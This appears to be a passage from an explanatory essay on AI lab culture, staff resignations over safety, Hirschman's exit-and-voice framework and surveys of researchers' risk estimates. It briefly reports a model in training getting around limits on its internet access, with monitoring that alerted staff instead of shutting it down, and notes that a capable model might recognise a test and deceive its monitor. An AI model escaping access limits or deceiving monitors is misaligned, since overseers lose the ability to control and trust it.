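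Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers would get less or pay more. Saying that everyone should slow down is not in itself an agreement. American law also generally leaves companies free to ask the government for rules, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such remarks, especially from executives who could order a slowdown. Hubinger can't order one, so a court is unlikely to mistake his warning for an agreement with OpenAI.

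## What do these attitudes show about the labs' internal culture?

David Robinson quit OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that this made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", a remark that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays from TechCrunch. Few people at a lab were there even three years earlier, so most accounts of its culture cover a short period and perhaps a single team.

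### Working at OpenAI

Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. That averages one launch every three and a half months during his time there.

He praised his colleagues but thought the company could not be careful enough while it "sprints from one launch to the next". 不懂经 adds that he and his colleagues had little time even to consider fundamental changes.

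OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models become more capable. His main example was the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI tightened its security afterwards, but a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI had designed the monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

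Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapid progress created a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, the company has to get things nearly right the first time, because it may have no chance to learn from its worst mistake.

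He wanted labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026). If three safeguards each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail together only one time in a million. But if a single fault, such as a badly configured server, disables all three one time in 1,000, the combined risk is about one in 1,000. Much of the slow planning therefore goes into finding faults that safeguards share. A capable model makes this harder because it might both recognise a test and deceive the monitor.

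Robinson said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. This may be the easiest of his criticisms to act on, since a company that hires thousands of people a year could hire some with that experience.

Robinson's line that AI companies don't know how to be this careful "but other people do" is a little too optimistic, because those other people would not know how to solve the whole problem. Nuclear engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. Robinson himself said that nobody has a complete definition of alignment, and he wanted a new science of it before anyone builds significantly stronger models. Nuclear power and aviation also learned a lot from accidents. For example, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body only after the Three Mile Island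 accident in 1979.

In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson told Simon (2026) that OpenAI's "culture is broken". According to 爱范儿, he wanted to discuss something deeper than rules or new laws, although Chen's headline describes him as asking for regulation. He thought Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme confidence, but that dangerous technology requires humility. Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson, called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knows, and took his departure as a sign that the problem was "too endemic to solve from the inside".

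OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is better evidence against Robinson than any spokesperson's statement, because a company that cared only about speed would have released the model. But the tests could have worked this time even if the staff who design them are badly overstretched.

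Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025, described a similar pace much more favourably. He helped build Codex, the company's coding agent, in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, got up with a newborn at 5:30 and was back in the office at seven. He admired how people rose at the company by having good ideas and carrying them out, even if they were poor at office politics. He also thought OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders assumed, though he saw more attention to practical risks, such as self-harm and bioweapons, than to an AI seeking power. He and Robinson broadly agree about the facts, but French-Owen was launching a coding tool, and someone who has to write the safety report probably sees a deadline differently.

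In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that month that it had to pursue safety, alignment and capability together. He admitted that the system meant to contain the models in the Hugging Face case was flawed. Even if the leaders mean what they say, staff may lack the time to act on it.

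Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in 2026, produced evidence about relations among OpenAI's leaders. In a deposition before the trial, Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so much of the memo was second-hand. It also concerned a few executives and provides little evidence of how ordinary teams handled safety. But it makes Sutskever's warm farewell message a few months later even harder to take at face value.

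### Anthropic's "ants"

Jacob Coxon described Anthropic as a place of constant discussion, where the self-described "ants" write essays to argue with one another. (The name is presumably a pun on the company's.)

Their willingness to change roles for the mission could be very useful for safety. If a model starts behaving strangely, the company can put good researchers on the problem within days, but it can move them just as quickly to the next training run. 不懂经 raises the concern that such a united organisation can turn the good intentions of many clever people into conformity.

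Coxon also said that the debate was extremely polite. Someone could tell a colleague that the company was about to lead the world to destruction, have a gentle conversation about it and end the video call. 不懂经 doubts that such conversations changed what anyone did next. Coxon was there for only four months and may have missed cases where they did. A better test would be to count the training runs or launches that an employee's essay had delayed, but labs don't normally publish such records.

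Robinson's essay also mentions ants. He wrote that in the "good" futures some enthusiasts imagine, machines regard New York or Chicago much as people regard an anthill, and he did not want his children to live in such a future. He objected partly on moral grounds. He thought a company that doesn't slow down for other people's safety is unlikely to teach a machine to do so.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

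The economist Albert Hirschman analysed choices like these in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work.

Hirschman began with the puzzle of why Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The state covered the railways' financial losses, so managers also had little reason to worry about losing those customers.

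Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the number of people working on AGI safety from about 30 to 16. The company as a whole was growing fast at the time. After Miles Brundage left and OpenAI dissolved his AGI Readiness team, a policy researcher who had worked closely with him also left, telling colleagues that she could now pursue the mission better elsewhere. Each such exit leaves the remaining critics with fewer allies, even if it also embarrasses the company.

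A lab employee who thinks some of her work is wrong can leave, speak up, or keep quiet, and each choice has a different drawback. If she leaves, she gives up her unvested shares and her access to the newest models, though another lab may soon replace both. If she stays and keeps quiet, she keeps her shares and access but continues to help with work she thinks is wrong. If she stays and speaks up, she risks her influence and perhaps her job. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers will probably make others more careful, whatever the reason for it. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought OpenAI should say what type of information had justified such drastic action.

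Employees' objections carry the most weight when their threat to leave is believable. According to Platformer, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in November 2023 unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could have carried out the threat. They were also expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without him, so we can't tell from their letter how much of their loyalty was to Altman, to one another or to the money. But the episode does show that staff can overrule a board when nearly all of them want the same thing.

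Employees have much less power when only some of them object. When OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's work for the Pentagon, Altman suggested that they might approve of one American military operation and disapprove of another. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he told them, according to The Decoder.

Strong loyalty can also keep someone in a job long after she has lost confidence in the company. Hirschman noticed that leaving doesn't help much if the organisation produces something that affects everyone. A researcher who leaves a lab still has to live with the effects of its models, whereas a customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it. She may feel that the worse things get, the more reason she has to stay, because her replacement would be less careful, and this reasoning sets no point at which she should leave.

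An employee who tries to influence her lab's decisions may not learn from experience whether she is wasting her time. If she has a 5% chance of changing each important decision, there is a 60% chance that she changes none of the first ten (0.95¹⁰). Ten failures are therefore only weak evidence that her managers never listen.

Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their superiors gave them the role of official dissenter. This eased the officials' consciences but made their objections predictable, so colleagues could discount them in advance. Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI's leaders listened, agreed and did nothing fits this pattern well. A lab that encourages long debates runs the same risk if employees come to value being heard more than changing anything.

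### What 20 resignations can show

Public resignations over safety don't, on their own, show how many of a lab's staff are worried. Suppose 20 people resign publicly over safety from a lab with 5,000 employees. If half the staff (2,500 people) share their fears, one worried person in 125 has resigned. If only 2% (100 people) do, one in five has. Either is believable, since quitting is expensive and people differ a lot in how much they will sacrifice.

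An increase is also hard to interpret. If 40 people resign the following year, more staff may have become worried. Or speaking out may have become easier, because former employees no longer face OpenAI's old exit terms or because Coxon's post showed how much attention a resignation can get.

Reporters then choose which departures to cover, and someone leaving for an ordinary reason, such as a long commute, isn't news. If 1,000 people left the labs in a year and 50 of them were alarmed about safety, journalists might cover half of the alarmed leavers and 2% of the rest. Readers would then see 25 alarmed leavers and 19 others. Even with no exaggeration, most of the departures in the news would concern safety, compared with only 5% of all departures.

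The people who stay are no more neutral. They may like their work, but a scandal could reduce the value of their shares, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can say about problems. Money can also make people distrust those who leave. According to 爱范儿, one reader of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who quits a lab for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and had sold. Some on the forum Hacker News compared him to the former Facebook employees who took the money first and expressed regret later. Others replied that people without savings can't afford to tell the truth, and that a speaker's wealth doesn't make their claims false.

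The defenders have the better argument, though disclosure would still help readers see whether a critic stood to lose by speaking. OpenAI can also easily contradict Robinson's claims about understaffed expertise and a failed shutdown if they are wrong, whatever his shares are worth.

Far more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter. If Anthropic and OpenAI were both growing steadily, about 12% of Anthropic's roughly 4,500 employees and 5% to 6% of OpenAI's roughly 6,000 signed on the first day. Google's first-day signatories would be about 4% of DeepMind's staff if they all worked there. Together, the first-day signatories would be about 7% of the roughly 15,500 people at the three labs.

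That is more than fifty times as many people as 20 resignations, but the other 93% could hold almost any view. Some may never have seen the letter before it appeared. An anonymous survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would be much more informative if most of them answered, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

### Four explanations for the warnings

People explain the warnings from lab staff in four main ways: the staff may be sincerely afraid, they may be advertising, labs may attract people who were already worried, or colleagues may persuade one another to worry. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

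| Explanation | What we should see | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | People say the same in private, and some give up money | Coxon gave up shares, and Kokotajlo was ready to | Most worried staff stay |
| Marketing | Warnings flatter the product and stop when they hurt the company | A reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell | Staff describe failures of control and ask for limits |
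| Worried people join | The fear comes before the job | OpenAI has hired AGI safety researchers since it began | Coxon became frightened while working there |
| Group pressure | People agree with colleagues, and the fear fades after they leave | Anthropic staff signed in larger numbers than others | Kokotajlo was still warning more than two years after he left |

Giving up money is useful evidence of sincerity because people seldom do it for show. Suppose an employee is equally likely to be sincere or merely promoting the company, and that 5% of sincere employees would give up a large grant of shares, compared with 0.5% of promoters. Giving up the shares then raises the chance that the employee is sincere from 50% to 91%, while keeping them lowers it only to 49%. So critics who say that employees can't be afraid because they still work there are relying on very weak evidence.

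Private statements are harder to find, but some have become public through Musk's lawsuit. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not yet exist, so he was not trying to sell its products. Both statements are good evidence of what Altman believed in 2015, but his views may have changed in the eleven years since, including because of the large sums of money now involved.

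More recent private planning has focused on a smaller disaster. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an October Axios report that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were "privately gaming out" a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They also wanted to educate members of Congress beforehand to influence the rules that would follow. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The executives seem to fear a disaster even when they aren't addressing the public. But planning for a cyberattack doesn't show that they expect extinction, and their interest in the rules is partly commercial.

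Marketing explains some executives' statements better than it explains resignations. Robinson told investors that OpenAI's culture was broken and its shutdown system had failed, so his essay would be very strange publicity for the company's eventual stock-market listing, though a few readers suspected that was its covert purpose. Newton mentions another suspicion, that companies warn about AI to shift the blame for it. That seems plausible when a chief executive says a race leaves him no choice, but much less so when a researcher blames her own employer.

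Lennard (2026) makes a different objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This could be true even if every executive is sincere. But fear of extinction doesn't seem to have stopped staff from worrying about other harms. Nearly a thousand of them signed the letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Pamela Mishkin worried mostly about jobs.

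Self-selection probably explains a lot about safety teams. 不懂经 notes that some people joined the labs because they knew AI was dangerous. But labs also lose potential recruits who think the work is too dangerous to do. Those who join are worried enough to care about safety but still willing to build the technology, so their average level of fear could be higher or lower than other researchers'. Fears that people held before joining may also be correct.

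Group pressure is the hardest explanation to test, because colleagues see the same evidence and hear the same opinions. Anonymous answers would help. If staff expressed much more fear under their own names than anonymously, they would probably be saying what their colleagues wanted to hear.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, offers a comparison with researchers outside the labs. It reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The median answer put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

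Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is higher than most of these, but not drastically so. Many of these researchers worked at universities, so the fear can't come only from the labs' marketing or from pressure inside their offices. But only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted for the survey took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The median also doubled when the question changed, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

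Opinion may have moved since then, as the models have improved a great deal. In a survey reported in November 2026, over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That goes further than the July letter, whose signatories asked only for the means to slow down. The result may not hold for lab staff, because most AI researchers don't work at a frontier lab, and those who most want to stop are unlikely to apply for a job at one. An Anthropic engineer could also lose millions of dollars on her shares in a slowdown, so her support for one would be much stronger evidence of fear than that of a university professor, who would lose very little.
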